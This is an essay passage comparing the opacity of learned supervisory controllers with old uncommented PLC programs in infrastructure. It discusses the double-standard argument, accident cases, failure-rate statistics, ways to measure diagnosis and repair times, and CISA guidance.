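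A forgotten rule can also affect what the supervisor learns. Suppose an old relay starts a second pump when the tank reaches 88%, so the site's records never show a higher level. A network trained on those records may learn that starting the main pump late is safe. If a later upgrade removes the relay, the network's parameters will not change, but the tank could overflow before the next hourly update unless the PLC has its own high-level rule.

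A site that plans to add a supervisor therefore has good reason to recover its old program first and test the handover with the supervisor switched off. Google described its written rules as a backup. If a waterworks goes years without using its backup, operators may have to rely on rules they have never seen in action, probably when something else has already gone wrong. Running the plant on those rules for one ordinary day each month would give operators practice and might expose a forgotten condition while there is still time to deal with it.

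## Whether learned controllers are judged by a stricter standard than old code

The manager of a waterworks might refuse to buy a learned supervisor because nobody can fully explain its choices, while the plant's PLC runs an uncommented program that nobody there can explain either. The argument is that a manager who accepts opacity in the old program can't reject the new system for opacity alone. The manager may still have good reasons to refuse, such as cost, too little testing or greater opacity, but has to state them.

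### From human judgement to old code

Philosophers call this the double-standard argument, and its best-known version compares algorithms with people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, discuss decisions such as bail and loans. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but people are often wrong about what influenced their decisions, and nobody asks a judge to describe what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues think it unfair to demand the inner workings of an algorithm when we accept a few sentences of explanation from a person. They would accept a comparable explanation of an algorithm's decision, such as which factors counted most or what change in the facts would have altered the result. They would set the standard by the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

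They do not make the comparison with old software. They write that traditional algorithms did not have the same transparency problem as deep networks, because people had set the rules by hand. In a footnote, they concede that even simple rules can have effects that are inscrutable after the fact, as happened with the two pumps that shared a generator.

A learned controller can match an old PLC's transparency more easily than a judge's, because a judge can at least offer a reason, whereas the operator's screen may show only that the pump is off. But matching the PLC is also a weaker argument for using the controller. People tolerate opacity in judges partly because they have no alternative, since nobody can inspect and rewrite a judge's mind. Engineers can copy a control program, test it on a bench and rewrite it with comments. When a program has gone unexplained for thirty years, it is often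 because nobody paid for that work.

### Replies to the argument

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They argue that engineers can design an algorithm as they like, so they are more responsible for its behavior than for another person's and should hold it to a higher standard. Their example is the 737 MAX. Explaining the Lion Air crash by saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high leaves out the reliance on a single sensor, which the engineers had to change.

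The MCAS example is a good objection to anyone who would accept human-style reasons as enough. But because MCAS consisted of written rules, the example supports demanding more of both learned controllers and old code, rather than holding learned controllers to a stricter standard.

Another of their arguments does apply only to some learned systems. They imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values and relies on a quantity such as:

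x1⁷ × (1 / x2³) × x4 × ∛x5

Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. A simpler explanation might approximate it, but nobody could check whether the approximation was faithful. The drain-pump network doesn't have this problem because its inputs are a water level and a price, but a controller with 50 readings might.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be as opaque as AI but denies that this settles the question. In Hill's view, hidden processes should be judged by whether they are stable, uniform and safe, and human ones are more so because they evolved slowly and vary little between people. Old code does only moderately well on that test. A PLC program is stable between edits, but so is a network with fixed parameters. Control programs are also not very uniform, because integrators and electricians patch them site by site. Their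 main advantage is that operators have watched them for years, which helps a lot on ordinary days but much less in rare events. AEMO found this when years of recordings had not revealed the limits on voltage dips.

An engineer could also answer that the old program's opacity was never acceptable, so the waterworks should improve both systems. Past accidents support this. AEMO restricted the wind farms within days of learning about the dip limits, and Boeing redesigned MCAS. In both cases people had tolerated the opacity mainly because they didn't know about it, so past tolerance is a poor guide to what is acceptable.

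This is the better reply, but it creates a problem if the waterworks applies it only to the purchase. A manager who rejects the supervisor for being opaque, and then has no budget to recover the old program, still has an opaque system and goes without whatever the supervisor offered. The manager should ask the same questions about each option the site really has, including a new written program with proper comments.

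### Comparisons that favour one side

Critics of learned controllers tend to compare a real neural network with an ideal program, such as the drain pump's single rung with its names intact. Few old waterworks have code that clear.

Defenders can make the opposite mistake by comparing the worst old plant with a laboratory demonstration. Bozzelli's customer had hundreds of unlabeled rungs, while the researchers who trained the canal controller could look up the reward and simulation they had just written. But when the customer's program was new, its author could presumably explain it. After 15 years, a learned controller's supplier may have retrained it several times, lost the early data and seen its developers leave. A fair comparison would use systems of similar age and upkeep.

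Published times can mislead in the same way. The few changes in version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years, including validation, while the canal controller's time of at most 41 minutes covers only training.

### Accidents without operating hours

Most of the well-documented accidents involve written rules, probably because written rules have run nearly everything for decades. Apparently no one has published total operating hours for either kind of controller across infrastructure, so nobody can turn the known failures into comparable rates.

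A short record can prove little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 50,000 written controllers have each run for 20 years with ten serious failures among them, or one per 100,000 controller-years. Fifty learned controllers have each run for two years without any, for a total of 100 controller-years. If the learned controllers were exactly as safe as the written ones, they would have had a 99.9% chance of a clean record. The 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 3% a year, nearly 3,000 times the written controllers' rate. To show with the same confidence that they were no worse, all 50 would have to run without a failure for about 6,000 years.

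An early record without serious failures can't show that the learned controllers are no worse than the old code, but a single serious failure in those 100 controller-years would be fairly strong evidence that they were worse, provided they did similar work.

Hours are also a poor unit, because a quiet night hardly tests a controller. NERC's relay figures are more useful because they divide misoperations by the number of times the relays acted. For a learned supervisor, the equivalent would be the number of storms, power cuts and sensor faults it had handled. The count should include each time the PLC's written limits overrode it, since those limits may prevent a bad decision from causing an accident.

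### Four times to measure

Engineers can measure the effects of opacity without waiting for accidents by introducing faults into a simulated plant and timing how long people take to deal with them. Four different time measurements would cover most of what operators and engineers lose when a system is opaque.

| Measure | Timing starts when | Timing stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The controller first acts wrongly | An operator reports it |
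| Time to diagnose | The operator reports it | An engineer can name the cause and reproduce the fault |
| Time to repair | The engineer has the cause | The controller handles that case correctly |
| Time to show that the repair broke nothing else | The controller handles that case | It has passed an agreed set of other cases |

The experimenters would also have to record wrong diagnoses and people who gave up, or the average diagnosis times would include only the successes. GE's eight weeks on the XA/21 fault count as a diagnosis time because the team reproduced the fault.

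The nine-parameter drain pump shows why the last measure matters. The network never starts the pump at the highest electricity prices. Adding "or x > 0.95" to its rewritten rules fixes this and changes the pump's decision on 0.9% of the chart of level against price. Raising the weight on the water level from 2 to 2.5 also fixes it but changes the decision on 12.6%, so engineers have 14 times as much changed behaviour to review. Changes to written rules can have wide effects too. For example, lowering the original limit from 80% to 70% affects a tenth of the tank's range.

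To find out how much of the difficulty comes from learning and how much from lost records, researchers could prepare four controllers for the same simulated waterworks:

- a written program with its names and comments
- the same program without them
- a learned controller with its training records
- the same learned controller without them

If crews took about as long with the two undocumented controllers, poor records would be the larger problem. If crews took much longer with the learned controller even when they had its records, the critics would have good evidence for a stricter standard. Both kinds of controller would need the same alarms and displays, because these probably affect how quickly crews notice a problem more than the controller does.

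### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have measured any of the four times for both a written and a learned controller in infrastructure.

The closest study to a comparison of learned controllers with old code is probably *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, by Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023). Its 34 participants worked with two kinds of driving controller and rated small decision trees easier to simulate and quicker to validate than neural networks. A decision tree is a series of if-then tests, much like written rules, but these trees were also produced by a training program, so the study compares two forms of learned controller. It suggests that form and size matter, since the trees had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the networks, and that operators could ask for a learned controller they can read. However, the participants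 were not repairing a fault in a running plant.

*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) is a better example of how to report results, although a language model did the work instead of people. The language model examined small neural networks, each with 1,218 weights, that play simple repeated games. In 62 of 66 attempts, it correctly identified the rules a network followed. Crayton then changed one network output so that the network played badly, and asked the language model to find and fix the fault.

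| Result | Attempts out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Found the fault | 5 |
| Repaired the network | 4 |
| Did both | 2 |
| Left the network no worse than before | 15 |

Reporting only the four repairs would have hidden that two came without a correct diagnosis and that three attempts did harm. Exactly reversing the fault required changing two weights, but the model typically changed one. These were toy networks and one mid-sized model with no tools, so the rates don't carry over to a waterworks. But the results show that being able to read a controller is not the same as being able to repair it, which is probably true of old ladder logic too. "No worse" is also a weaker test than "broke nothing else", because a patch can introduce a new mistake and still improve the overall score.

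Other studies cover learned systems only. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), 15 experts searched a training program for five planted faults, with and without a debugging tool. *ASQ-IT* (2023) compares two ways of helping people find faults in a trained agent. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), 92% of the users surveyed could repair a program that plays *Super Mario Bros* so that it finished a level, though only 62% could make every change they wanted. Most of the users surveyed stressed that it was important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began.

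For written rules, *Automated Deductive Verification for Ladder Programming* (2019) describes debugging ladder logic as particularly difficult, slow and costly. This is a judgement made to support a new checking tool, and it can't be compared with any of the results for learned systems.

### What CISA asks of operators

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 shows roughly what standard governments would like learned controllers to meet. It links a lack of explainability to longer recovery times and harder troubleshooting. Its main requests to infrastructure operators have obvious counterparts in older equipment, and rule-based systems have fallen short of several of them.

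| Request for AI systems | A case where rule-based equipment fell short |
|---|---|
| List the AI components and whatever relies on them | Some grid companies left energy management systems off their risk lists |
| Log inputs and outputs | SCADA was too slow to record the loss of wind power in South Australia |
| Require vendors to disclose features and signs of improper behaviour | The models that AEMO received left out the dip limits |
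| Test away from the live plant before using the system | Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include a faulty sensor |
| Keep a way back to traditional automation or manual control | FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they needed to monitor the grid by hand |

These are well-known failures, not a representative sample. No survey appears to show how many rule-based systems would meet the same requests. Some probably would, especially in industries that require program changes to be documented.

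CISA wants companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. Much of the older equipment could never meet that standard. PLCs have always started pumps without human approval, and the South Australian turbines shut down within seconds. Some extra caution is reasonable for a controller with a short record, but the speed of the equipment is a reason to be careful with both learned and rule-based controllers.

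In other respects, written systems face stricter rules. The CISA guidance is voluntary, whereas airliner software needs certification and NERC can enforce its standards. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of some industrial sites. It also says that companies may apply the guidance to logic-based automation, and it counts ladder logic as a form of AI that doesn't use machine learning. A company could therefore use the same document for learned and logic-based controllers.

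The guidance is least demanding about the automation a site falls back on. CISA mentions outdated, proprietary and bespoke equipment mainly as an obstacle to collecting data for AI, and tells companies to make sure they can revert to traditional automation if the AI fails. If nobody at a waterworks can explain its uncommented PLC program, operators could follow this advice by switching off the learned supervisor, but the pumps would then run under that program.
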